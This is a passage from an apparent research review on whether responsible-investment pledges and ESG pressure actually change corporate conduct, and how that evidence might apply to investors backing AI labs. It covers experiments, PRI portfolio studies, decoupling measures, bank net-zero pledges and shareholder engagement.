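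That result seems to conflict with investors' insensitivity to impact. The two may be compatible if investors care whether a fund has any effect at all, since the experts had cast doubt on that. The private investors' comments also suggest that they confused selection with influence, because they were thinking about the good done by the companies in the fund.

### Owning good companies or causing good

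Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues (2025), in *The moral preferences of investors*, tested directly whether people bid differently for a share when buying it changes how much money a charity has. They auctioned shares in invented companies to 832 people recruited online, all of whom had passed a quiz on the rules. Each person bid on a company that gave part of its profit to charity, one that took money away from charity, and one that did neither. In one version of the auction, the charity gained or lost the money whether or not the participant bought the share. In the other, it did so only if the participant bought it.

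Their model of the bids can be written as

Bid = base + λ × (s + v × c)

Here s is the dividend the share pays its owner, c is the amount the company gives to charity (negative if it takes money away), and λ measures how closely bidders attend to the numbers, with 1 meaning full attention. The value of a dollar given to charity, v, depends on the version. That dollar is worth α to a participant who owns the share and β to one who does not. If the charity gets the money whether or not the participant buys the share, buying adds only the difference, so v = α − β. If the gift depends on the purchase, v = α. People who care only about consequences have α = β, so they should pay nothing extra when the charity gets the money anyway. People who care only about what they own have β = 0, so they should bid the same in both versions.

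When the gift was made regardless of the purchase, bids rose by 37 cents for each dollar given and by 61 cents for each dollar of dividends. The ratio gives α − β = 0.61, so people valued a dollar of their company's giving as much as 61 cents of dividends, even though their bid had no effect on the gift. This is strong evidence for value alignment. When the gift depended on the purchase, bids rose by 55 cents for each dollar given and by 65 cents for each dollar of dividends.

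Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of impact-seeking, because the rise from 37 to 55 cents was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). This does not rule out impact-seeking. Taken at face value, the figures for the second version give an α of about 0.85 and hence a β of about 0.24, which would be a moderate concern for consequences. College graduates showed a slightly larger gap between the two versions, at the edge of significance.

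Bids in this experiment rose almost in proportion to the donation, which conflicts with the flat response to tons of carbon. Heeb and colleagues suggest that the difference is due to the unit, because people can compare a donated dollar directly with a dollar of their own. AI safety is harder to measure than donations or carbon. Investors have no agreed unit for the risk a lab avoids, so they could well be even less sensitive to how much safety they are buying.

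If value alignment is investors' main motive, "safe AI" funds could sell well but have little effect on how AI is developed. Their customers would pay extra for shares in a careful lab even when other buyers wanted the same shares, much like a fund with Oehmke and Opp's narrow mandate. Value alignment should be more useful in shareholder votes, since these concern companies that people already own.

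### Reputation and having done enough already

Choices in an experiment may not match what people do with their savings. *Why Do Investors Hold Socially Responsible Mutual Funds?* (Riedl and Smeets, 2017) addresses this problem by linking an experiment to customers' actual holdings at a large Dutch fund provider. In an anonymous game, one investor could send up to €50 to a stranger, the researchers tripled the amount, and the stranger decided how much to send back. Nobody could build a reputation by being generous, so the amount sent back is a fairly clean measure of concern for others.

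Investors who split the money equally were 14 percentage points more likely to own a responsible equity fund than those who kept it all, a large difference given that only 16 per cent of the sample owned one. Profit doesn't explain this well, because the responsible funds charged higher fees and nearly half of their owners expected them to return less than ordinary funds. Among owners, though, generosity did not predict the share of equity holdings they invested responsibly, which averaged 23 per cent. As in the carbon experiment, concern for others seems to affect whether people take part more than how much they do.

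Riedl and Smeets also found signs that social image matters. People who said they often talked to others about their investments were more likely to own a responsible fund. Those who talked a lot but had been selfish in the game held smaller responsible stakes, as one would expect if they wanted only enough to be able to tell others they invested responsibly.

Brodback, Heimann and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Motivations for Socially Responsible Investing*, found no effect of public image on responsible investing. They asked 3,092 clients of three French financial institutions how they would invest a €5,000 prize, which one of them would win. Some learned that the institution would publish the winner's portfolio on its website, but this changed neither the number who chose the responsible fund nor the amount they put in it.

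Neither result is conclusive. Talkative investors may differ from quiet ones in other ways, such as how much they hear about new funds. In the French experiment, each client was very unlikely to win and have a portfolio to show off. A company that announces a billion-dollar investment in a "responsible" AI lab has a far larger audience than anyone in either study, so image could matter much more to it.

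Brodback and colleagues also tested moral licensing, the tendency to feel free to skip one good deed after doing another. Some clients could donate part of the prize to charity before investing it, and others only afterwards. Being asked about the donation first lowered the share who chose the responsible fund by 2.5 percentage points, from around 90 per cent, but did not significantly change the average amount invested responsibly. The researchers report that licensing affected only clients who believed strongly in the power of responsible behaviour, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that these clients differed from sceptics.

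Bonnefon and colleagues found no such effect. The chance to donate did not significantly reduce what people would pay for shares in a generous company. After adjusting for attention, participants valued each dollar the company donated at roughly 60 cents, whether or not they could donate themselves. However, they donated after bidding, so they had not yet done the good deed that might have licensed them to bid less. Riedl and Smeets found that responsible investors gave about 41 per cent more to charity than others. This is compatible with licensing, because people who are more generous overall can still become less generous for a short time after a donation. A wealthy person who funds AI safety research might feel freer to back a careless lab, but on this evidence the effect would be small.

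How the funds were presented had a much larger effect than any of these. An official ethical label raised both the number of responsible investors and the average amount by about 2 percentage points. Showing clients two funds instead of five raised the responsible fund's share of the money from 29 to 57 per cent. Most of that increase is nearly automatic, because clients who split their money evenly would put 20 per cent in the responsible fund if they saw five funds and 50 per cent if they saw two. But a bank that puts a "safe AI" fund on a short list could still sell a lot of it to people with no strong views about AI.

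### From savers to the backers of AI labs

None of these experiments used AI companies, and most involved little money. Bonnefon and colleagues gave participants about $2 to bid with, although multiplying the amounts by five did not change the pattern. The carbon experiments used larger sums but carried out only a few participants' choices. Researchers also produced the impact themselves, through donations or carbon projects, so investors could be sure of it in a way that buyers of real funds can't.

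The larger limitation is that the experiments studied private savers, not the organisations that finance AI labs. Warm glow is an unlikely reason for a pension fund or a cloud company to commit billions of dollars, though individual executives may feel it. Evidence on what institutions hold after signing the PRI is a better guide to their behaviour. The experiments apply more directly to savers who can now buy shares in a listed lab such as Anthropic, and to the fund companies that will compete for their money.

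## Measuring the gap between investors' promises and their portfolios

An institution that signs the PRI makes a public promise about how it will invest, and large institutions regularly disclose which shares they own, so researchers can compare the promise with the portfolio. They first have to decide what a responsible portfolio looks like. They also have to consider that a fund can improve its portfolio without improving any company in it.

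### What PRI signatories own

Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues (2022), in *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?*, studied the share portfolios of 10,689 institutions around the world between 2003 and 2017. By 2017 the sample included 684 PRI signatories, which held $18 trillion of the institutions' $32 trillion in shares. The researchers gave each company the average of its ESG ratings from three agencies, after rescaling each agency's ratings to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 1. They then scored each portfolio:

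Portfolio score = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of the portfolio's value in company i, and sᵢ is that company's average rating. A fund with 70 per cent of its money in a company rated 1 and 30 per cent in a company rated −0.5 scores 0.55.

Outside the United States, signatories scored about 13 per cent of a standard deviation higher than non-signatories, after allowing for differences such as size and trading style. If portfolio scores follow a bell curve, this small gap would move an average institution from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. US signatories scored slightly lower than other US institutions, but the difference was at the edge of statistical significance.

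A snapshot like this can't show whether signing made any difference. Gibson Brandon and colleagues therefore matched each signatory with a similar institution that had not signed, and followed both from three years before the signature to three years after. Relative to their matches, signatories' scores rose by about 14 per cent of a standard deviation outside the United States, but did not rise in the United States. The non-US result is better evidence that signing made a difference, though an institution may sign because it has already decided to change its portfolio.

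Gibson Brandon and colleagues also used annual reports to the PRI to sort signatories by how much of their share portfolio went through any kind of ESG process. Outside the United States, signatories that reported covering their whole share portfolio scored 17 per cent of a standard deviation above non-signatories. US signatories that reported the same scored no better than non-signatories, although they held fewer shares in alcohol, tobacco, gambling and fossil fuel companies.

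US signatories that reported no ESG process, or left the figure out, had the worst scores. They made up about a quarter of the US signatories' yearly records and scored 0.26 standard deviations below US institutions that had never signed. Their scores were especially poor if they had recently earned low returns, served retail rather than professional clients, had been in trouble over their own conduct, or had joined the PRI in 2013 or later.

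A fund could have a low score because it deliberately buys badly run companies to reform them, but the reports give little sign that US signatories were concentrating on reform. Only 78 per cent of them reported engaging with companies on ESG issues, compared with 89 per cent of signatories elsewhere. Those that did engage had no better portfolio scores over the next three years, though reform might take longer than that.

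A more likely explanation is that signing helped institutions attract business. US institutions attracted more money from clients after joining, and the signatories that reported no ESG process attracted the most. Clients apparently couldn't tell which signatories were sincere, as signalling theory predicts when a pledge is easy to make and nobody enforces it. The PRI expelled no investors during the study period, and in 2020 it delisted five for failing to meet its minimum requirements.

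Legal caution may also have contributed to the gap. US regulators' position on whether pension managers may consider ESG issues has changed with the party in the White House. In Britain, the Law Commission, an independent body that reviews the law, indicated in 2013 that considering ESG issues was compatible with a manager's duty to clients. British signatories had scored below British non-signatories until then, but their scores improved relative to non-signatories afterwards. This is a single event in one country, but it suggests that some signatories wanted to keep their promise and were unsure whether the law allowed it.

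Gibson Brandon and colleagues cite Kim and Yoon, who found that US mutual funds did not have better ESG scores after signing. They also cite a study of hedge funds by Liang, Sun and Teo (2021), in which signatories earned lower returns than their peers if their managers' incentives were poorly aligned with clients' interests. Because the low returns appeared where managers had the weakest reason to serve clients, they fit the idea that some managers sign to attract money. Low returns alone don't prove that a pledge is empty, since sincere responsible investing can also reduce returns.

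All of these results describe the PRI at an earlier stage. More than 4,000 investors reported to it in 2025, according to Wells and Belsom of the PRI, and regulators now examine ESG claims more closely than they did in 2017. The averages may have risen or fallen since.

### Responsibility that only changes hands

An average rating is a rather abstract thing to own. Bateman and Goldberg (2022), in *Portfolio Responsibility for ESG Characteristics*, propose a more concrete measure. They work at Aperio, an asset manager that belongs to BlackRock. In their scheme, an investor who owns 2 per cent of a company is responsible for 2 per cent of whatever it does, such as the carbon it emits or the people it employs:

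Portfolio responsibility = Σ (pₙ / mₙ) × Jₙ

Benchmark responsibility = (p / m) × Σ Jₙ

Active responsibility = portfolio responsibility − benchmark responsibility

Here pₙ is the amount the investor holds in company n, mₙ is the company's market value, and Jₙ is the quantity of interest. The investor's total holdings are p, and the whole market is worth m. The benchmark is what the investor would be responsible for if it spread the same money across every company in proportion to market value. Active responsibility therefore measures how the investor's choices change its share of the harm or benefit.

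Suppose the whole market consists of two AI labs, each worth $50 billion. Lab A has 10 safety incidents a year and Lab B has 40. A responsible fund invests its entire $10 billion in Lab A. Other investors own the rest of the market.

| | Responsible fund | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding in Lab A | $10 billion | $40 billion | $50 billion |
| Holding in Lab B | $0 | $50 billion | $50 billion |
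| Portfolio responsibility (incidents) | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| Benchmark responsibility (incidents) | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Active responsibility (incidents) | −3 | +3 | 0 |

The fund can truthfully say that it is responsible for 60 per cent fewer incidents than an ordinary investor with the same money. But the labs still have 50 incidents a year, and the other investors are now responsible for three more than their benchmark. Active responsibility always adds up to zero across all investors, however many investors and companies there are. Investors' stakes in each company add up to the whole company, so their portfolio responsibilities add up to everything the companies do, and so do their benchmark responsibilities.

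Now suppose that the fund keeps $5 billion in each lab and persuades Lab B to cut its incidents from 40 to 30, which lowers the total from 50 to 40. The fund is responsible for four incidents, one at Lab A and three at Lab B. Its benchmark is also four, so its active responsibility is zero. On this measure, the fund that prevented ten incidents looks worse than the fund that prevented none. For this reason, Bateman and Goldberg warn against confusing responsibility with impact.

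The measure is still useful for checking whether a fund's holdings match what its brochure implies. Bateman and Goldberg tried it on a hypothetical $10 million investment in a version of the S&P 500 index without fossil fuels, using data from May 2022. The investor was responsible for about 4,570 tons of carbon emissions a year, 10 per cent less than with the ordinary index. But the fund did worse on human rights. The proportion of companies with a robust human rights policy, weighted by the fraction of each company that the investor owned, was 7.0 per cent for the fossil-free fund and 8.5 per cent for the ordinary index. This was because fossil fuel companies were more likely than average to have such a policy. Investors who screen companies on one issue can't assume that their portfolios will also improve on others.

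The formula also doesn't account for whether an investor has a say in the company. Amazon's stake in Anthropic carries no ordinary votes, but the formula would give Amazon the same responsibility for Anthropic's conduct as an investor with a voting stake of equal value.

### Reading what pension funds write

Investors also describe their policies in annual reports, which software can now process in bulk. *Walk the green talk?* (Bauer, Broeders and van Ool, 2024) analysed 938 annual reports for 2016 to 2021 from 160 Dutch pension funds, which owned 98 per cent of the country's pension assets.

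Bauer and colleagues first used a keyword search to find passages that might concern sustainable investing. They then used a language model, which they had trained on sentences they labelled by hand, to discard false matches, such as a remark about a favourable "economic climate". The model classified 92 per cent of test sentences correctly. From the remaining text, they calculated three measures of awareness (how much a report discusses the subject) and two of implementation.

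| Measure | Dimension | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | Awareness | Sentences about sustainable investing ÷ all sentences in the report |
| Spectrum | Awareness | Number of topics the report discusses, out of 27 |
| Specificity | Awareness | Number of paragraphs that give the fund's own actions, detailed results or checkable targets |
| Variety | Implementation | Number of strategies the fund uses, out of five, such as divestment and private engagement |
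| Scope | Implementation | Value of the asset classes that the policy covers ÷ value of all the asset classes considered |

If a fund holds €6 billion in shares and €4 billion in government bonds, and its policy covers only the shares, it has a scope of 0.6. A paragraph reporting 1,620 engagements with 564 companies counts as specific, unlike one containing only the observation that climate change poses challenges for investors.

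At the end of 2018, many of the funds signed an agreement with charities, trade unions and the Dutch government to bring their investment policies into line with international guidelines on business conduct and human rights. These funds were larger than the others and more likely to believe that sustainable investing pays, so Bauer and colleagues matched them with similar funds that had not signed and compared how the two groups changed.

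After signing, funds mainly wrote about sustainable investing in more concrete terms. They published almost three more specific paragraphs than their matches, an increase of over 50 per cent on the average report. The other four measures, including intensity and spectrum, did not change significantly, so the funds did not devote noticeably more space to sustainable investing or cover more topics.

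The estimates for implementation are too imprecise to confirm the apparent gap between what signatories say and what they do. Their margins of error run from a loss of about 0.6 of a strategy to a gain of about 0.7, and include changes in scope of up to 13 percentage points in either direction. The study therefore rules out a dramatic improvement but not a moderate one. Signatories may also have started earlier than other funds, which then caught up.

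The agreement's terms explain much of the result. They required the funds to describe their strategies and how they applied them to different types of asset, but not to adopt any particular strategy or cover any particular asset. The funds got better at what the agreement specifically required, but they didn't do all of it. In 2021 the agreement's own monitoring committee found that only 13 per cent were implementing it thoroughly.

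Text analysis relies on the investor's own account, so even the implementation measures show only what a fund says it has done. They also count all versions of a strategy equally. Dutch law has banned investment in cluster munitions since 2013, so a fund that excludes only the makers of these weapons is just obeying the law. It still gets the same credit for divestment as a fund that also sells its tobacco and oil shares.

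### Subtracting practice from policy

Researchers can measure decoupling more directly by listing what an organisation says, listing what it does, and subtracting one from the other. *ESG Policy–Practice Decoupling* (2025) does this for companies instead of investors. It starts with the 633 items that the ESG database ASSET4 records about each company. It removes overall scores, performance figures, scandals and items that apply to only one industry. It then sorts what it can of the rest into internal actions, such as adopting a practice or tool, and external actions, which it recognises by words such as "publish", "announce" and "claim". After dropping items with too much missing data, it has 22 external and 19 internal actions for the environment:

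Decoupling index = 10 × (external actions ÷ 22 − internal actions ÷ 19)

The index runs from −10 to +10. A company with 11 external actions and 5 internal ones scores 10 × (0.50 − 0.26), or about 2.4, which means it says more than it does. The study calls any positive score greenwashing and any negative score "brownwashing", where a company does more than it advertises.

Among 1,323 listed US companies between 2016 and 2022, about 12 per cent had positive environmental scores and about 75 per cent had negative scores. The average score fell from −0.74 in 2016 to −1.42 in 2021. These results would be surprising if most corporate responsibility were just talk.

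But the labels are much too strict. Since 22 and 19 have no common factor, the two fractions can be equal only if a company takes every action on both lists or none at all. A company with 11 external actions and 10 internal ones scores −0.3 and counts as brownwashing, although its two fractions are almost equal. The study's main finding, that over 80 per cent of companies are misaligned, is therefore partly a result of how the score is calculated. Nor does a score of zero show that a company behaves well, because a company that promises nothing and does nothing also gets it.

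The size of the score is more informative than its sign, but it has problems. The index gives a cheap practice the same weight as an expensive one. It also measures effort rather than results, because the study removed the performance figures. ASSET4 relies heavily on what companies report, so a practice a company falsely claims to have adopted could count as an internal action. And because the two lists don't correspond item by item, a company could break its promise on water pollution and make up for it in the index with an unrelated recycling programme.

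### When the yardsticks disagree

Any errors in ESG ratings carry over into the portfolio scores based on them, and agencies often disagree about the same company. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared five agencies in a 2019 working paper and found an average correlation of 0.61 between the agencies' ratings, according to MIT Sloan. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

The published version of that research, *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022), compares six agencies and divides their disagreement into three parts. Differences in scope, meaning which issues an agency considers, account for 38 per cent. Differences in how agencies weight each issue account for only 6 per cent. The remaining 56 per cent comes from measurement, where agencies assess the same issue and reach different answers. For example, one agency might rate an AI lab's security by counting its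 security certificates, while another counts its breaches.

Investors can't fix this by choosing their own weights, because weights cause little of the disagreement. Agreeing on a list of issues would help more but would leave the largest part of the disagreement in place. Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's general opinion of a company influences its marks on specific issues. Good marks from one agency on ten issues may therefore partly reflect that single opinion.

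Gibson Brandon and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging three agencies. If every rating were the same underlying quality plus an independent error, the share of the variation in an average of k ratings that reflects the real quality would be

Reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between any two agencies. With r at 0.61, a single rating has a reliability of 0.61 and an average of three has a reliability of 0.82. This is probably optimistic, since agencies that consider different issues are not measuring the same quality, and agencies that believe the same misleading company report make the same mistake.

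Random errors in ratings make small differences between investors harder to detect, so they could hide a real improvement among US signatories. However, the researchers detected an improvement in other countries using the same ratings, though in a larger sample, and the estimated change in the United States was slightly negative. The main results were also similar when they used each agency's ratings separately. The contrast between US and other signatories is therefore unlikely to be just noise. Because the agencies disagree about what makes a good company, it is harder to say what a difference of 13 per cent of a standard deviation means in practice.

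Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against having a regulator impose one official rating, because it would fix an imperfect measure in place, companies would learn to manipulate it, and rating agencies would lose their reason to improve. They maintain that existing ratings contain useful information despite the noise.

### What a study of AI investors would need

Portfolio scores would reveal little about the main backers of AI labs. With so few leading labs, a fund that owns a stake in one receives that lab's score. Amazon owns stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an average of the two labs' scores wouldn't show what Amazon had asked of either. Private holdings are also harder to see. Gibson Brandon and colleagues limited their study to listed shares, and note that investors disclose less about their other assets. Anthropic's stock market listing should help, because large institutions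 will now routinely disclose their holdings of its shares, but those disclosures won't show what its earlier backers negotiated in private.

The formula for active responsibility needs only the size of each stake, the value of each lab and some fact about the lab's conduct. It could show, for instance, whether a "safe AI" fund owns less of the labs with frequent incidents than an ordinary technology fund does. If the chosen fact is whether a lab has published a safety framework, the measure becomes useless once every lab has one. Because the measure is zero-sum, it also could never show that the fund had made any lab safer.

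Researchers could start with text analysis, which would take the least work because pension funds and other large institutions already publish reports on responsible investment. They could count the paragraphs that say something specific about AI safety before and after an institution signs a pledge. The Dutch evidence suggests that the writing would improve before the portfolios changed, especially if the pledge asks only for explanations.

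The decoupling index is the most promising, provided that researchers match each promise with the action that would fulfil it. For an investor this could be

Gap = 1 − (promises with a documented action ÷ promises made)

Suppose a venture fund signs a pledge with five promises, such as asking about safety tests before investing, and then invests in ten AI companies, so it has 50 promises to keep. If its records contain a matching action for only 20 of them, the gap is 30 out of 50, or 0.6. Researchers would also need to estimate what the fund would have done without the pledge. If a similar fund that never signed took the same actions in 15 of 50 cases, the pledge probably explains only about five of the 20 actions.

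To measure the gap between an investor's safety pledge and its portfolio, researchers would need the dated text of the pledge, the questions the investor asked before each deal, the contract terms, the investor's votes or board papers, and a list of deals it turned down over safety. They would need these records from before and after the pledge, and from investors that did not sign. Investors keep nearly all of this private, and some of it they may never write down.

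The PRI offers a partial model for getting such data, because signatories must report publicly every year to remain members. But it encourages outside audits without requiring them, and it cautions that its published data may not reflect what signatories currently do. An AI pledge would need reports that cover individual deals, and an auditor who could compare a sample of those reports with the contracts. The PRI results suggest that the auditor should begin with investors that joined late, have recently earned poor returns and sell mainly to the public.

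## Studies of whether responsible investors change companies

An investor whose portfolio matches its promises may only have picked companies that were already good. To find out whether investors also improve companies, researchers need a change in the amount of responsible investment that is unrelated to how those companies were already behaving. Such changes are rare, and one of the best comes from the star ratings that savers use to choose funds.

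### More money for responsible funds

Heath and colleagues studied US mutual funds that present themselves as socially responsible, and the companies those funds owned between 2010 and 2019. The researchers read the documents of 134 such funds, all of which claimed to choose well-behaved companies, and 81 per cent of which also claimed to press companies to improve. To avoid relying on ESG ratings, they collected 18 direct measures of conduct, including official records of pollution and workplace injuries, employees' reviews of their employers, and the make-up of boards.

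The funds did select better companies. A company with one standard deviation more SRI ownership released roughly half as much pollution per dollar of sales. But the funds were no more likely to own companies that had recently improved, so a polluter that cleaned up could expect little reward from them unless it became one of the best.

To test for influence, Heath and colleagues used the ratings of Morningstar, a research firm that gives funds between one and five stars for their past returns, adjusted for risk. Two funds with almost the same record can fall on opposite sides of a cut-off. The researchers matched SRI funds with ordinary funds of the same type, with similar size and returns but one star fewer. Savers followed the stars, and the SRI funds ended up with about a quarter more money relative to their matches. SRI funds mostly spend new money on shares they already hold, so the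 researchers could predict which companies would gain responsible owners by luck:

Predicted rise in SRI ownership = Σ 0.229 × (each lucky fund's earlier stake in the company)

If two lucky funds owned 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent of a company, its predicted rise is about 0.34 percentage points.

These companies did not become cleaner. All four estimates suggested slightly more pollution, but none was statistically significant, even after three years. Funds that claimed to engage with companies had no more effect than funds that didn't. Extra SRI ownership did not lead to more shareholder proposals on environmental and social issues either. The proportion of women on boards rose by about 0.4 percentage points, but with 18 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false positive is about 60 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁸), and the increase was not statistically significant after correcting for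 this. Heath and colleagues call the funds' behaviour "impact washing", because the funds promise both to select companies responsibly and to influence them, but do only the first.

The test provides strong evidence about cause and effect, but only for small changes in ownership. SRI funds owned just 0.27 per cent of the average company, and few managers would notice an increase of a quarter from that level. The method could reliably detect only changes in total pollution of about 18 per cent or more. It therefore provides little evidence about the effect of an investor with a large stake and a specific demand. In the raw data, companies in which SRI funds owned as much as 8 per cent improved no faster than others. That comparison can't establish cause, but it gives no sign that larger stakes would have worked.

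### Banks with more than half the market

From 2021, members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance pledged to align their lending with net zero emissions by 2050 and to set earlier targets for the dirtiest sectors they finance. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) uses the European Central Bank's loan records to follow 331 banking groups, 34 of which had joined. Those 34 provided over 60 per cent of bank lending in Europe, so lack of size can't explain what happened with the alliance. Members also lent a larger share of their money than other banks did to mining, which includes oil, gas and coal.

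A simple before-and-after comparison would have flattered the pledge. In an earlier version of the paper, Sastry and colleagues reported that lenders did cut credit to the sectors they had targeted, but that banks with a pledge did not change their lending differently from the rest. The later version isolates the pledge with a triple difference:

Effect = (change in targeted lending − change in other lending) at pledging banks − the same gap at other banks

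Suppose banks that made a pledge cut loans to targeted sectors by 6 per cent and raise other loans by 2 per cent, a gap of −8 percentage points. If banks without a pledge show the same gap, the estimated effect of the pledge is zero. In their strictest comparison, Sastry and colleagues looked at loans from different banks to the same company, so they would not count a fall in the company's own demand for credit as an effect of the pledge.

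The pledging banks' lending to targeted sectors rose by about 1 per cent on this measure, and the data rule out a cut of more than about 2.7 per cent. These banks also did not charge targeted companies noticeably more. The researchers then looked for effects of engagement. Companies whose main lender had joined the alliance were no more likely to set their own climate targets, and the verified emissions of 844 companies showed no significant fall.

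Sastry and colleagues write that they can rule out even moderate effects. That claim is fair for lending, but the emissions estimate is less precise, and a fall of 7 per cent would still be within its margin of error. The data also end in 2023, two years after most of the banks joined, and the banks' first targets were for 2030.

Joining did seem to improve the banks' reputations. Their ESG ratings rose by an average of 0.6 of a notch (a full notch is the step from AA to AAA). But this estimate covers only banks that joined, so it may include a rise that happened at all banks.

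Refusing to lend should be a powerful threat, because companies often depend on a long relationship with one bank, but the pledge didn't require any bank to use that threat. The alliance could remove a bank for failing to report its progress, but it was unclear what would happen to a bank that reported missing a target. Members later voted for more flexible rules, according to Sustainable Investor. Sastry and colleagues also quote the 2024 shareholder letter of Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, who wrote that the bank would use the word "commitment" "much more reservedly in the future".

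### After a change of rating

Even if owners and lenders rarely make demands, a company might improve to please the agencies that rate it. *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2023) followed 4,679 changes in MSCI ratings in a sample of 3,665 listed US companies between 2013 and 2020. Of five major agencies, MSCI was the only one whose scores helped to explain what US ESG funds owned after accounting for the other agencies' scores. MSCI grades each company from CCC to AAA relative to its industry, so a company can lose a grade because its rivals improved.

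Investors reacted, though slowly. Two years after a downgrade, ESG funds owned 13 per cent less of the company, and two years after an upgrade, 17 per cent more. A downgraded company's shares returned 2.4 per cent less than expected over the first year. Lenders may react as well. Steffen's *Do Debt Investors Care about ESG Ratings?* reports that after an agency changed its method, the spreads on downgraded companies' loans (the interest above a benchmark rate) rose by about 12.5 per cent, which would take a spread of 4 percentage points to 4.5. These spreads come from trading in existing loans, so the companies would pay more only when they next borrowed.

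Companies barely responded to this pressure. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel found no change in how much companies invested over the next two years, and no significant change in how they managed environmental or social issues. Only their governance changed, improving after a downgrade and worsening after an upgrade. Berg and colleagues suggest that governance reforms may be cheaper and less controversial. Chance could also explain part of the pattern, since a company tends to look better after an unusually bad year. But the environmental and social scores would then probably show the same pattern.

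A downgrade may be too vague to act on. It reflects dozens of issues and the performance of rivals, so managers can't tell from it which change would win investors back. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel contrast their result with that of Gantchev, Giannetti and Li (2022), who found that companies in an international sample improved their environmental and social practices after bad news coverage of those practices. A news story about a spill identifies the problem, which may be why the results differ, though differences in samples and methods could also explain the contrast.

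### When dearer capital backfires

Raising a company's cost of capital could even make its conduct worse. Hartzmark and Shue (2024), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, explain why with a standard formula for the present value of a project:

PV = C / (r − g)

C is the cash the project brings in next year, g is the rate at which that cash grows, and r is the cost of capital. Suppose a dirty project pays a steady $10 million a year, while a cleaner one pays $6 million next year and grows by 4 per cent a year. At a cost of capital of 10 per cent, both are worth $100 million. If investors raise the cost of capital for both to 12 per cent, the dirty project's value falls to $83 million and the cleaner one's to $75 million. The cleaner project loses more value because more of its income comes later.

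To see whether companies behave this way, Hartzmark and Shue sorted them by greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue, using data for 2002 to 2020. The dirtiest fifth emitted 261 times as much per dollar as the cleanest fifth. After a year in which a dirty company's shares returned 10 per cent, it cut its emissions by about 8 tons per million dollars of revenue, which is more than the average clean company emits on the same revenue. Dirty companies became dirtier after losses, while clean companies hardly changed after either gains or losses.

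Share prices might rise because investors expect a company to become cleaner, so Hartzmark and Shue repeated the test with the returns of other companies in the same industry and found a similar pattern. They also looked at changes in the cost of capital that were unrelated to how well a business was doing. In some periods, for example, investors are especially keen on dividends, which makes capital cheaper for companies that pay high dividends. Dirty companies again became cleaner when their capital got cheaper. Their conclusions are the same in a 2026 version of the paper.

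These results concern emissions per dollar of revenue. A company short of capital also shrinks, so its total emissions can fall even while it emits more per unit of output. The shocks also didn't come from responsible investors, so companies couldn't reverse them by cutting emissions. An investor who offered cheaper capital in return for reform would give dirty companies a reason to improve, but Hartzmark and Shue find that sustainable funds mostly reward large percentage cuts in emissions, which are easiest for companies that emit little. The insurer Travelers emitted about 33,000 tons of carbon in 2021, and the building materials company Martin Marietta emitted about 5.1 million. If Travelers eliminated its emissions, it would save as much carbon as Martin Marietta would by cutting its own by 0.7 per cent.

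### An investor that kept asking

The best evidence that investors can change companies comes from one large asset manager that gave researchers its records. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2012) describes how the manager recorded its private contacts with companies. It logged some as "raising awareness" of an issue and others as a "request for change", and recorded a "milestone" when the company made an improvement. The manager contacted one technology company three times before the company announced a recycling plan, which counted as a milestone.

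Karakaş (2015) summarises the final results, which cover 2,152 sequences of contacts with 613 US companies between 1999 and 2009. The manager succeeded in 18 per cent of the sequences, typically after two or three contacts and about a year. The success rate was 24 per cent on governance and 13 per cent on environmental and social issues, despite more contacts on the environmental and social issues. Success was more likely when the company had a reputation to protect and the capacity to change, and when the manager had already succeeded with the same company. Support from other investors and interested groups also helped, particularly on environmental and social issues.

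In the year after investors first contacted them, companies that agreed to a request returned 7.1 per cent more to shareholders than companies of similar size, while those that refused did no worse than usual. Agreeing may have caused the gain, since sales per employee and return on assets also improved. But well-run companies may simply be more likely both to accept sensible requests and to perform well. The result also suggests that many of the requests were for profitable changes, which companies can agree to more easily than measures that protect only outsiders.

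The 18 per cent success rate may overstate how often the asset manager caused a change, because the manager recorded its own successes and some of the companies might have acted anyway. Greenpeace, for example, had already pressed the technology company on environmental issues before the manager first made contact. Many successes were also modest. Cambridge Judge Business School (2015) gives the examples of new environmental initiatives at Apple, new commitments on human rights and online expression at Yahoo!, and a social responsibility report at the manufacturer Illinois Tool Works. On the ladder of change for AI labs, a new commitment or report would reach only the first or second rung.

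### A place in an index

A stock index can put similar pressure on companies without owning shares in them. FTSE Group launched FTSE4Good in 2001 as an index of companies that meet social and environmental criteria. Funds track such indices, and companies display the logos in their reports as evidence of good conduct. FTSE designed the index purely as an investment tool but later made improving companies' behavior an explicit aim.

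In *SRI Indices and Responsible Corporate Behaviour*, Slager (2012) used interviews, archives and statistical analysis to study how FTSE's socially responsible investment index influenced companies. FTSE kept raising the criteria, so a company that did not improve risked losing its place. FTSE's staff also discussed the criteria with companies and advised them on how to comply. Companies adjusted their behaviour to meet the rising standard, and Slager identifies these discussions as one of the main reasons.

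This is good evidence of how the pressure worked, but weaker evidence of how much it achieved. Companies that valued their place in the index may have been most willing to improve, and staff interviewed about the index may have overstated its effect. Companies can also learn to meet the criteria without improving anything the criteria don't measure. A *Financial Times* columnist mocked this in 2003 with a story about two inspectors checking Santa Claus's corporate governance and supply chain. Slager concludes that balancing what an index can measure against what it should measure takes a lot of work.

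### What the successes have in common

In the two more successful cases, somebody told the company what to do, came back to check, and had something to withhold.

| Source of pressure | What companies were asked to do | Follow-up | What refusal could cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRI funds (Heath and colleagues) | Usually nothing visible | Little sign of any | Very little, given the small stakes | No reliable change in conduct |
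| Banks with net zero pledges (Sastry and colleagues) | Left to each bank | Left to each bank | Credit, but banks did not restrict it | No detectable change |
| ESG downgrades (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel) | Improve a broad score | Later ratings | A somewhat lower share price | Better governance only |
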